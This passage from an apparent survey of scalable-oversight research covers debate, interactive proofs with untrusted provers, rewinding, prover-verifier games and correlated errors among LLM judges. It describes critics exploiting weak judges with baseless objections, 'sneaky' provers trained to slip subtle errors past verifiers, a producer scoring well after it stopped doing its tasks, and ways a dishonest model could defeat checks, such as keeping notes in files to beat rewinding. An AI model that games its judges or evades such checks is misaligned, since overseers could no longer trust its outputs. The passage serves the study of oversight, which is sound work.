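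Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) did let the producer choose its answer. Their set-up resembled DeepMind's, with a producer, a critic and a weaker judge working on mathematics problems. The producer became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with baseless objections.

Training can still favour right solutions when the judge's verdicts are a poor guide to which solutions are right, because training usually compares solutions to the same problem. Suppose the critic's attacks reduce the reward for right solutions to 0.2 and for wrong ones to 0.1. The judge now rejects most solutions of either kind, but training still favours the right ones because they receive a higher reward.

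Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to saturation. The model used by Wells and colleagues could already solve and assess most of the problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why its reasoning had to be artificially shortened. When most solutions are right, a critic has few real errors to find and can win only by attacking sound work. But the critic trained by Kenton and colleagues also dominated without word limits, on problems far from saturated, so saturation can't be the only reason critics exploit judges. The word limits may explain much of the difference. The models, problems and training methods also differed, so the two experiments can't settle the question. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which discusses both experiments, describes preventing judge exploitation as an open challenge.

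Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment (2026) studied the same question without training a model. For each question, they sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. They calculated what would happen if the producer drew n of its solutions at random and submitted the one the judge scored highest. A larger n puts more pressure on the judge. With n = 10, the highest-scoring of the 50 solutions has an 18% chance of being submitted (1 − (49/50)^10), compared with 2% for a random choice. The same calculation works for selecting the most damaging critiques or the best rebuttals.

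The 28 questions covered programming, Lean proofs and visual puzzles. In programming, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made accuracy fall as n grew, which is reward hacking without any training. Adding a critic removed this effect. A rebuttal raised accuracy further in programming and on the puzzles but lowered it for the Lean proofs.

Selecting the most damaging critiques gave no measurable improvement over using ordinary ones, though Arcadia Alignment's samples were too noisy to rule out a small benefit. This result seems to conflict with preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which a frozen critic was no better than no critic. A possible explanation is that during training, a producer can learn what a particular critic misses, as happened with the frozen critics of Wu and colleagues, and use it on every question. Selecting solutions one question at a time can't reproduce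 this, because it only picks from solutions the producer would write anyway.

### Tasks without known answers

Kenton and colleagues tested debate only on mathematics, and their judge assessed only the final answer. If a critic finds a faulty step, the final answer may still be right, so the judge may have to solve the problem to decide. In theory, one false step is enough to decide a debate, so this setup loses part of debate's advantage. But mathematics may also make judging easier, because an objection to a calculation is either right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive falsehoods to be harder to recognize on subjective tasks.

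Mistaken verdicts may also do more harm in debate than mistaken labels do in ordinary training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that learn only from verdicts and never see the right answers. It constructs problems that the best learner can master after d mistakes if every verdict is correct. If k verdicts are wrong, the number of mistakes any learner makes grows at least in proportion to d × k. By contrast, in a standard setting where the learner sees the answers and k of them are wrong, it can eventually keep its error rate close to the share of wrong labels.

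Lechner and colleagues also describe problems that competing debaters can't learn at all but that cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes. These problems show that making debaters compete isn't always the best way to teach them. They are worst cases built for the proofs, though, so they don't predict how often such difficulties arise in practice.

For tasks without known answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest measuring progress with a more powerful judge that isn't used to train the producer. Liu and colleagues graded their producers in much the same way, using a reference judge far larger than the judges used in training. That reference judge gave high scores to a producer that had stopped doing its tasks.

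## Interactive proofs with a single untrusted prover

Debate assumes that at least one of the models argues for the truth, but people need oversight most when they don't know whether they can trust any model. In *How to Avoid Debate* (July 2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi propose a method that drops this assumption and checks a single model that may lie about anything.

Under the theorem IP = PSPACE, which Adi Shamir published in 1992, a fast verifier can check the answer to any problem in PSPACE by questioning one untrusted prover. Debate covers the same class of problems with two models. The second model therefore seems unnecessary, except when some steps of the computation consult a person or the web, because the theorem does not apply to such computations.

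### Why the classical theorem fails for human judgment

The proof of IP = PSPACE turns logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. These formulas match ordinary logic at 0 and 1, but they also have values at other numbers, such as x = 5. The computation becomes a polynomial, and two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at no more than 10 points. If the prover describes the wrong polynomial, the verifier can compare it with the correct one at a point chosen at random from a million, and will detect the error at least 99.999% of the time.

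A step that asks for a person's judgment has no such formula. A person can say whether clause 700 of a contract is sound, but the test would also need values for that judgment at inputs that don't correspond to any clause. IP = PSPACE therefore doesn't relativize, meaning that it doesn't hold for every oracle. DEBATE = PSPACE does relativize, which is a large part of why researchers turned to debate. According to Chen and colleagues, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute holds that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

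A better proof couldn't solve the problem for all computations. Suppose a program asks a person about each of a contract's 10,000 clauses and approves the contract only if all of them are sound. One clause is faulty, and the model reports it as sound. The other 9,999 answers give no evidence of the false report, so a verifier that checks 300 random clauses has a 3% chance of finding the faulty one. In a debate, the second model could point it out.

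Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof can be efficient for every computation that uses an oracle. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) lists related results going back to 1988. It adds that efficient checking remains impossible in general even if the dishonest prover has limited computing power.

The exception is an oracle that is itself a low-degree polynomial, for which Chen and colleagues need only one query. Any database can take this form. For example, if a database has two records, v(0) = 1 and v(1) = 0, the formula (1 − r)v(0) + r·v(1) gives those records at r = 0 and r = 1, and gives −2 at r = 3. But values at points with no record generally depend on every record, so the verifier needs someone trustworthy to compute them from the whole database. This may be feasible for a fixed archive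 but not when the oracle is human judgment.

### Results that survive some false answers

For other oracles, Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility by requiring the computation to be ε-robust, meaning that its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change.

Suppose a program combines 10,000 human judgments into a verdict that survives changes to any 1% of them. A model that reports a false verdict must then have falsified more than 100 judgments. If the verifier picks 300 of the questions at random and puts them to people, the chance of finding at least one false answer is about

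1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

The number of checks needed depends on the share of false answers, not on the total number of judgments. With a million judgments and the same 1% of answers false, 300 checks still give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If changing just over 0.1% of the answers could change the verdict, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

The requirement is stricter when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose the program first asks which section of a contract is riskiest and then asks about every clause in that section. The model can give one false answer at the start, directing the program to a harmless section, and answer everything else truthfully. A robust verdict would have to hold in this case too.

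Like Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Chen and colleagues argue that a result means little if a few errors can overturn it. They also suggest using redundancy to make results more robust, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer, but leave open how to make this precise.

Having several people judge each item protects the verdict against occasional human error, but it doesn't help against a dishonest model if a single item can decide the verdict. Suppose five people judge each of 1,024 clauses, and the contract passes only if a majority approves every clause. To hide one faulty clause, the model has to falsify three of the five answers about it. The verifier would need to check about 3,200 of the 5,120 answers for a 95% chance of finding at least one of those three. With one judgment per clause, about 970 checks would be enough.

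### Fixing the questions in advance

The verifier has to check the questions as well as the answers, because the model supplies both. Suppose the program should query clause 700, which is faulty. The model could instead list a question about clause 3 and truthfully answer that clause 3 is sound, and a spot check would confirm that answer. The model could also wait until the verifier picks entries to check, then give true answers only for those.

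The protocol therefore has to make the model commit to a complete list of questions and answers before the verifier picks any to check. The model must also prove that the program, given these answers, asks exactly these questions and reaches the claimed verdict. This proof doesn't involve a person, because once the answers are fixed, the program is an ordinary computation and the classical methods work again.

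In the most efficient version for robust computations, Chen and colleagues have the model commit to its list with a hash tree. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and finding two texts with the same code is infeasible in practice. The model computes a code for each entry, then a code for each pair of codes, and so on until only one is left, which it sends to the verifier. When the verifier later requests an entry, the model sends it with the neighbouring code at each level of the tree, 14 codes in all for a list of 10,000 entries. The verifier uses these to recompute the final code, which won't match the one sent at the start if the model has changed the entry.

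This version is secure only against provers that can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is secure against provers with unlimited computing power and uses checksums to hold the model to its list. This second version needs many more rounds of questions, and the verifier's work grows with the size of the computation. The number of human judgments also grows with the number of stages at which questions depend on earlier answers.

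### Rewinding the model

Guan and colleagues hold the model to its list by resetting it between questions, without using cryptography. Whoever runs the model can save its state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question, which no one can do with a human witness. The restored model has no memory of the first question, so it can't tailor its second answer to its first.

Suppose a model claims that 60 of the first 100 answers on its list are "yes", when the true number is 40. If the verifier asks for the answers one by one in a single conversation, the model can adjust the later ones so that the total is 60. If the verifier instead restores the model to the same state before every question, the model has no record of its earlier answers. The answers must then come from a list fixed in advance. For that list to contain 60 "yes" answers, at least 20 of the 100 must be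 false, and a spot check can find them.

In the actual protocol, the model runs the whole computation and records every oracle answer and intermediate result. It writes the record in an error-correcting code, which makes any two different records differ in a large share of positions. The model doesn't send this record. The verifier saves the model's state, then restores it before each request for a small piece of the record, so the pieces are as consistent as excerpts from a finished document. From a few pieces, the verifier can check that the computation leads to the claimed result. With the model's help, it then reads a random sample of the recorded questions and answers and compares those answers with the oracle's.

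The guarantee holds even against a model with unlimited computing power, and the honest model's work grows only in proportion to the length of the original computation. Guan and colleagues also applied rewinding to a large batch of hash calculations, an ordinary computation that uses no oracle. Their prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times faster than the prover in a leading cryptographic system. Part of the gain comes from a lower security setting. Guan and colleagues consider this setting sufficient because a cheating model gets only one attempt per run, which the verifier sees, while a cheating prover in the cryptographic system can retry in private any number of times.

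The guarantee fails if the model has any outside storage that the verifier doesn't restore. A model that can write to a file could record each question there and read the file after the verifier restores the model. Coding agents routinely have access to files, and a model that can post on the web can leave notes there. The verifier would have to restore the agent's whole environment or block the agent's access to any part that can't be restored, which may include websites the task requires.

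### The handwritten-digit experiment

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol with a judge modelled on one from an early debate experiment by Irving and colleagues. The judge is a small image classifier that receives only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and it identifies the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels are random. The classifier serves as the oracle, and each query checks whether it outputs a particular digit for a particular set of six pixels. The prover claims that the classifier outputs a certain digit for a majority of many such sets.

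The researchers used 50 images and increased the number of pixel sets from 256 to 2^26, or about 67 million. The verifier's median number of oracle queries stayed at about 76, and its chance of accepting a false result was less than one in a trillion. At the largest size, direct evaluation takes 840,000 times as many queries. The verifier also needed about an eighth of the time that direct evaluation takes, but the prover needed about 60 times as long.

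The number of queries stayed low because the results were robust. At least 30% of the oracle's answers could have been changed without changing the median result. The table shows how many answers a verifier has to check when at least a given share of a long list is false. The last column applies the experiment's limit on the chance of missing every false answer, about one in two trillion.

| Share of false answers | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Checks at the experiment's standard |
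|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 80 |
| 10% | 29 | 270 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,828 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 28,400 |

Guan and colleagues chose images for which the smallest version of the computation survived changes to at least an eighth of the answers. They acknowledge that a verifier could settle this question without a prover by trying about as many random pixel sets and counting the results. A prover becomes useful when the program processes the answers further or uses some of them to choose later questions, and the test programs do neither. The prover was a conventional program that followed the rules, so the experiment did not test the protection against cheating, which rests on the theorem.

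### Which tasks fit

To use these protocols, someone has to write down the full procedure for reaching the answer, including which judgments it needs and how it combines them, though the procedure may be far too long for a person to carry out. This is realistic for surveying thousands of documents with the same questions, but much less so for a new research plan or a software design. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem tasks that people don't know how to do themselves.

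Requiring robustness rules out many other tasks, possibly including the researchers' own examples. Chen and colleagues describe a contract in which every passage must be correct. Guan and colleagues describe a model that reads hundreds of pages of records to decide which laws a company has broken. A single false answer could hide the problem in either case, because one faulty passage can spoil a contract and one page may prove a breach.

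A less demanding question can give a more robust result, but not for every contract. If the question is whether at least 95% of passages are correct, the result is fairly robust for a contract with 99% correct but very fragile for one with 94.9%. The verifier also has to know how robust the result is to decide how many answers to check. In the digit experiment, Guan and colleagues calculated the robustness from all of the oracle's answers, which nobody would have in a real task.

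The honest model needs the oracle's answers too. If the oracle is a database, the model can look them up. If it is human judgment, either people have to make all 10,000 judgments, which the protocols are meant to avoid, or the model has to predict them. Both protocols reject the result after a single wrong answer. A model that predicts 99.9% of judgments correctly and reports the true verdict would therefore pass 300 checks only 74% of the time.

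Allowing a few wrong answers could help. If the verifier made 600 checks and allowed up to two wrong answers, this model would pass about 98% of the time, while a model that had falsified 1% of the answers would pass about 6% of the time. It is still unclear how many real tasks meet all of these conditions, and Chen and colleagues call for experiments to determine which ones are robust.

### A person as the verifier

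In these protocols, human judgments define the right answer, and a program does the checking. In the September 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues, which is the source of the conference-schedule example, a person does the checking instead, and the protocol allows for mistakes. The person questions a model about a fixed claim, rejects the claim at the first failed check, and accepts it after enough checks have passed.

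The number of checks depends on two quantities. Let q be an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and let c be a lower limit on the chance that the person performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes each check with a probability of at most

1 − c(1 − q).

For random checks of the schedule with 100 requirements, q is 0.99. If c is 0.9, the limit rises to 0.991, and the number of passed checks needed to bring the chance of accepting a false claim below 5% rises from 299 to 332. Zhang and colleagues consider a person who can make 20 checks, which is far too few. The person can also ask follow-up questions about suspicious entries, but these are not guaranteed to expose a conflict. If the person uses half of the checks for such questions, the total number of checks required doubles.

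Human mistakes can also cause a true claim to be rejected, because it must pass every check. The guaranteed chance that a true claim passes is the product, over all checks, of the chances that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly. With 332 checks and a 90% chance that the person performs each one correctly, this product is practically zero.

Interactive proofs are more practical with stronger checks. Suppose a model outputs C as the product of two large matrices (tables of numbers), A and B. A person can check this by picking a random column v of zeros and ones and comparing A(Bv) with Cv. This takes much less arithmetic than multiplying A by B, and if C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time.

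Zhang and colleagues compare five such checks with a single full multiplication, which they assume a person performs correctly 93.8% of the time. The upper limit on the chance of accepting a false claim is 3.3% for the five short checks and 6.2% for the full multiplication, so only the short checks meet a 5% target. The comparison depends on untested assumptions about human reliability. If the full multiplication were half as mentally demanding as Zhang and colleagues assume, it would also meet the target.

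The framework covers only claims that are definitely true or false and that a person can check piece by piece. Zhang and colleagues exclude creative work, contested judgments and claims about how a program behaves on every possible input.

In the experiments, one language model defended an answer and another questioned it freely, without using checks that have a known chance of exposing an error. No people took part. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers and 15% of its wrong ones without any change to the answer. On 513 harder questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Acceptance was therefore useful evidence that an answer was correct on the easier questions, but not on the harder ones.

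Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the science questions. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these answers. It accepted 9.1% when they also told Sonnet that it faced a smaller model and should keep up a convincing defence, but the difference could be due to chance. A more inventive prover might get more wrong answers accepted than either figure suggests.

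## Training provers and verifiers together

Interactive proofs depend on checks designed by people, which many tasks lack. A prover-verifier game instead aims to develop a checking method by training two models together. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea for yes-or-no questions. The prover sees the question and sends one message. The verifier, which is too weak to answer reliably alone, reads the message and decides on an answer. Both models are trained, unlike the judge in DeepMind's debate training, which stayed frozen.

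### Payoffs and the order of moves

The verifier tries to give the right answer, while the prover always tries to get a "yes". If the verifier gives "yes" a probability of v, the losses that the two models try to minimize are

prover: −log v

verifier: −log v if the right answer is yes, −log(1 − v) if it is no.

At v = 0.8, the prover's loss is 0.22 whichever answer is right. The verifier's loss is also 0.22 if the right answer is yes, but 1.61 if it is no, so the two cooperate on true claims and compete on false ones.

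In one experiment, each picture was a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue cells containing a plus sign, and the question was whether the plus was blue. The verifier could examine only part of the picture, so it relied on the prover's messages to choose where to look. Suppose half of the pictures have a blue plus, and the verifier must commit to a rule before the prover chooses its messages.

| Verifier's rule | Prover's best message if the plus is red | Verifier's accuracy |
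|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | Any message | 50% |
| Accept if the cell at the named place is blue | The place of any blue cell | 50% |
| Accept if there is a whole blue plus at the named place | No message works | 100% |

If the verifier moves first, the prover can choose the best reply to its rule, so any weakness that a prover could exploit will lower the verifier's accuracy. Anil and colleagues prove that if the verifier chooses its rule first and sees the question afterwards, the game's equilibria are exactly the complete and sound proof systems. The theorem assumes that the verifier can follow at least one rule that gives such a system.

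Other orders of play can fail. If the prover moves first, the verifier can adapt to its messages. Any message that differs between red and blue pictures would help the verifier recognize the red ones, so the prover does best by revealing nothing. If both choose at once, they can get stuck with a verifier that ignores all messages and a prover that sends useless ones, because neither gains by changing alone. If the verifier sees the question before choosing its rule, it can choose to always answer "yes" or always answer "no", whichever is right for that question, without checking anything.

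Finding the best rule for a verifier that moves first takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues updated the two models in turn. To test the result, they froze the verifier and attacked it, both by training the prover further and by directly searching for messages that the verifier would accept. The verifier trained in this game rejected all or nearly all false claims. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected none, because it had not been trained against a prover that misled it.

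### School mathematics in rounds

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models at OpenAI. They found that training a model only for correct final answers made its solutions to school mathematics problems harder to check. The solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still mostly right. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

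Their remedy used a large prover and a small verifier, both from the GPT-4 family. Depending on its prompt, the prover tried to get the verifier to accept either correct solutions (the "helpful" role) or incorrect ones (the "sneaky" role). In each round, the verifier first learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original model and the provers of all earlier rounds. The prover then learned to play both roles against this verifier, on a separate set of problems. Both models restarted from their original state in the next round, so only the verifier's training data changed.

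A solution that scored below the average for the same problem and role earned the prover a reward of −1. For any other solution, the reward was its margin above the average if it was correct in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky role, and minus that margin if not. Suppose four solutions score 2 above, 1 above, 1 below and 2 below the average, and only the second is correct. Their rewards are −2, 1, −1 and −1 in the helpful role, and 2, −1, −1 and −1 in the sneaky role.

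The sneaky prover's errors became subtler over the rounds. One early solution adds 45 and 90 to get 110, and multiplies 3 by 60 to get 150. A later one divides 1,150 square feet of wall by 400 square feet per gallon of paint and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounds up to four gallons instead of three, and the rest of the calculation is consistent with that number.

The verifiers became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues attacked each one with new provers trained only to deceive it, and over five rounds these provers generally needed more training to succeed. Two of the three kinds of attack still worked until round 4 against a verifier trained with a thousandth as much computation as the prover. Against a verifier trained with a hundredth as much, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 training steps.

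The method worked only for some sizes of verifier. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, training was unstable and produced poor solutions. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. The researchers suspect that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself, although poorly chosen training settings could also explain the failure.

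A verifier can also learn to recognize a prover's style instead of its errors. Under an alternative reward that put correctness ahead of persuasiveness, the helpful and sneaky solutions stayed so different in style that a very small model could tell them apart, and the verifiers did not become steadily harder to fool. With the main reward, the two styles were almost indistinguishable by the last round, so training gave the verifier more incentive to check the mathematics.

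### Human judges and the legibility tax

The helpful prover's solutions also became easier for people to check, although it trained only against a small model. In the main test, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgments, each within 45 seconds. They became faster and more accurate over the rounds. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, even though the prover solved many more problems. Each person saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, so accepting more of them would not have raised accuracy.

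The evidence that people found the sneaky solutions increasingly hard to judge is weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could have contributed to the increasing difficulty.

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other model's at 80%. The more accurate model is better if nobody will check the solutions, but a person who checks each one may prefer the helpful prover.

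Some of the loss may arise because the model has to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Kim and Lee therefore separated the two jobs. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer. Training rewards the translator for making right solutions convincing and penalizes it for making wrong ones convincing.

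The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were right. A prover trained in the ordinary game got 22.3%. That gap may overstate the benefit, because the ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, as Kim and Lee acknowledge. They used older models with 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. About 43% of the translated solutions were wrong, so a reader depends on the verifier to reject them.

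Both experiments used known answers in training. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned on such problems will carry over to tasks without known answers, but they did not test this.

### Conversations and several provers

In Anil and colleagues' game, the prover sends a single message, so the verifier can't ask questions. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, also point out that the theorem assumes the verifier can avoid errors entirely. Under that assumption, the game covers only problems in NP. If some error is unavoidable, an equilibrium may not be a valid proof system, because a verifier that minimizes its average loss may accept false claims on rare questions if that helps it on a common one.

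Their own game instead uses the verifier's worst-case error. The verifier minimizes L₁ + L₀, where L₁ is its highest chance of error on any true claim and L₀ is its highest chance of error on any false claim. The prover minimizes L₁ − L₀. If the verifier moves first and can question the prover, the approximate equilibria are exactly the valid interactive proofs.

Hammond and Adam-Day describe several protocols within the same framework.

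| Protocol | Provers | Messages | Problems covered in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues' game | One | One | NP |
| Debate | Two opponents | Many | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | One | Many | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof with two provers | Two that can't see each other's messages | Many | NEXP |

In NEXP, a larger class than NP, both the solutions and the time to check them can grow exponentially with the problem's size. Like the separate copies of a debater in cross-examination, the two provers can agree on a story beforehand, but neither knows what the verifier has asked the other.

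Each of the two neural interactive proofs also has a zero-knowledge version, in which the verifier learns only whether the claim is true. The colour-blind verifier, for example, learns only whether the two balls differ. If they do, the record of the test consists of his own coin tosses and matching answers, which he could have written himself. To get this property, Hammond and Adam-Day add a second verifier trained to extract information and a simulator trained to imitate the conversation without access to the prover. The prover's reward is higher when the imitation is good. Such a proof could let a company show that its model's answers are right without helping others copy the model.

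In the first experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs of about ten points had the same structure. A verifier can test this by picking a random point in one graph and asking the prover for the matching point in the other. With one prover and many messages, the verifier learned to recognize matching graphs almost perfectly. The other protocols brought no improvement. In Anil and colleagues' game, the verifier can't ask for the matching point, and the method was harder to learn with two provers.

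In the second experiment, GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o mini was the verifier, which had to decide whether a Python program met its description. Half of the programs contained a planted bug, typically a change of about seven characters. Every protocol was somewhat more accurate than a verifier trained alone, and the two neural interactive proofs improved accuracy the most, by around 11%.

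Much of that gain may reflect a weak baseline. The lone verifier had come to reject too many programs because it learned only from its own correct verdicts. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its verdicts with the true answers during training, its average accuracy rose greatly, while the protocols' averages changed little. The protocols did improve in the worst case, with fewer programs on which the verifier was wrong in all ten attempts.

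The training methods in these experiments did not directly minimize the worst-case loss, so the theorem does not apply to the resulting verifiers. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating the work as a guarantee of safety. They also note that such games train a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, a skill that could also work on people.

### Models that prove each answer

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues train only the prover. The verifier is a program that people write and prove to be sound. In their experiment, they trained a model to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove that its answer was correct.

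For 36 and 84, the answer is 12. The model can prove this by supplying the numbers −2 and 1, because

−2 × 36 + 1 × 84 = 12.

The verifier confirms that 12 divides both 36 and 84 and that the sum equals 12. Any common divisor of the two numbers must also divide this sum, so none can be larger than 12. If the model had answered 6, it could not have completed the proof, since every sum of this form is a multiple of 12.

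A verifier has soundness error s if it accepts any given wrong answer with probability at most s, whatever the question and the prover's strategy. In this example s is 0. Amit and colleagues call a model β-self-proving if, on questions drawn from a given source, it convinces the verifier of its answer with probability at least β. Its accuracy on those questions is then at least β − s.

The rate β is an average, like a benchmark score, and may fall when the questions change, but the limit s applies to every question separately. Someone who knows only that a model is right 90% of the time can't tell whether a particular answer is correct, but a sound verifier lets them check it. If the model does worse on unfamiliar questions, more of its answers will fail the check, but each wrong answer still has at most a probability s of passing.

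If s isn't zero, retrying until an answer passes weakens this protection, but repeating the check on each answer reduces s.

Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train such a model. It can imitate records of successful proofs, or it can try to convince the verifier and learn from the attempts that succeed. They regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train large language models, as implementing the second method. However, a program that supplies rewards may be unsound, as with the lenient tests in SWE-bench.

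### Measured and proved soundness

Kirchner and colleagues could measure their verifiers' robustness only against the attacks they tried. If a learned verifier rejects all of 1,000 independent wrong solutions from one attacker, we can be 95% confident that its false acceptance rate for that attacker is below about 0.3%. This limit doesn't apply to an attacker that trains for longer or uses another method. Kirchner and colleagues also define soundness only against provers from the same family of models, so a more capable prover would require a new test.

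They too prove a theorem linking equilibria to sound verifiers, but it assumes a prover that can adopt any strategy. They acknowledge that real language models don't meet this assumption and that training isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium. The theorem explains why the game has the right incentives, but it doesn't give a value of s for the trained verifier.

A proof of soundness for a fixed verifier covers every attacker, including those that know exactly how the verifier works. But it assumes that the verifier carries out every check exactly, as Zhang and colleagues point out about the classical theory. A program for checking divisors can do this, but a language model following the same instructions may make mistakes. The proof also needs an exact definition of a right answer, which exists for common divisors but which someone would first have to write for a research report.

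## Errors that checker and producer share

A language model used as a checker has no proof of soundness, and it may have been trained on much the same text as the producer. If so, whatever led the producer to a wrong answer can also lead the checker to accept it. A second checker, added to catch what the first one misses, may have the same weakness.

### Two checkers that miss the same errors

Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of wrong outputs, and an output gets through only if both accept it. If their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of wrong outputs get through. In general the share is

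m² + ρm(1 − m),

where m is each checker's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they always coincide. With ρ = 0.5, the share is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12%, three times as high. The second checker accepts only 20% of wrong outputs overall, but 60% of those that the first one accepted.

On hard tasks, correlated errors remove most of the benefit of a second checker. Suppose a producer is right 5% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones. Then 19% of accepted outputs are right. Requiring acceptance by a second checker with the same rates and independent errors would raise that share to 52%. If the two checkers' errors have a correlation of 0.5 on both right and wrong outputs, the share is only 27%.

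For larger panels, a standard formula converts correlated checkers into an equivalent number of independent ones. Let each checker's error count as 1 and a correct verdict as 0, and let σ² be the variance of this number. The sum over k checkers has k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ², so the average has variance

σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

The average of n independent checkers has variance σ²/n. The two are equal when

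n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

which is the panel's effective number. Nine checkers with ρ = 0.4 have an effective number of 2.1. Adding more can never raise it above 1/ρ, or 2.5.

The effective number describes how noisy the panel's average is, not how often all its members miss the same error. Suppose nine checkers each miss 20% of errors, and they all give the same verdict on half of the outputs and judge the rest independently. The correlation between any two of them is then 0.5, and about 10% of wrong outputs pass all nine. If the checkers were fully independent, about one wrong output in two million would pass all nine. Other patterns of agreement with the same correlation between pairs let through a different share of wrong outputs, so anyone who relies on unanimous approval has to measure how often it is wrong.

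### Panels worth about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The majority answer among 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which gives an effective number of 2.2.

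A majority vote among the nine models was right 72.0% of the time. In a simulation with the same individual error patterns but independent votes, the majority was right about 94% of the time, even after allowing for some items being harder than others. The models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of the errors are debatable because people often disagree about such sentences, but the effective number was still only 2.7 on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

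Much larger panels do little better. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 models were worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes on three tasks of this kind. On a different measure, which compares the spread of the models' votes with the spread of human opinion, the panels were as good as 2.3 to 3.8 people drawn at random. A panel's effective number therefore depends on what the panel is supposed to estimate.

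A panel with a low effective number can still be useful, even though most of its members add very little. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* (2026), which labelled product data for online shops, had an average correlation of 0.36 and an effective number of 2.6, yet the panel did better than any single member. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge matched or beat the panel. But someone without known answers might not be able to tell which judge is best, so a panel can still be a reasonable choice.

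All of these tasks have short answers from a fixed set. Kohli warns that the correlation may differ for code review or open-ended writing, where a checker can be wrong in many more ways.

### The same wrong answer

Correlated errors matter most when the checker solves the task itself and compares answers, because it then accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake as the producer. Suppose the checker is wrong on half of the questions that the producer gets wrong and, when both are wrong, gives the same answer as the producer 60% of the time. Its false acceptance rate, the share of the producer's wrong answers that it accepts, is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30.

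In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from the Helm leaderboard, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

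When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they were more accurate overall. In a regression on the Helm data, this agreement was 13.5 percentage points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company added 2.2 points. On the Hugging Face data, higher accuracy added 5 points, a shared company 6.6 and a shared architecture 7.6. Many of the Hugging Face models are variants of a few open ones, which may explain the difference.

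Part of this agreement probably comes from the questions, because a tempting wrong option attracts any model that doesn't know the answer. Random choice is therefore a low baseline. Mistakes in the answer key could also help explain why agreement rises with accuracy. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer are counted as making the same error, and these cases are a larger share of an accurate model's errors.

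Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two independent models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would both be right on 64% of them and choose the same wrong option on 1.3%, so they would agree on about 65% by chance. If two models with this accuracy actually agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is 0.42. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.

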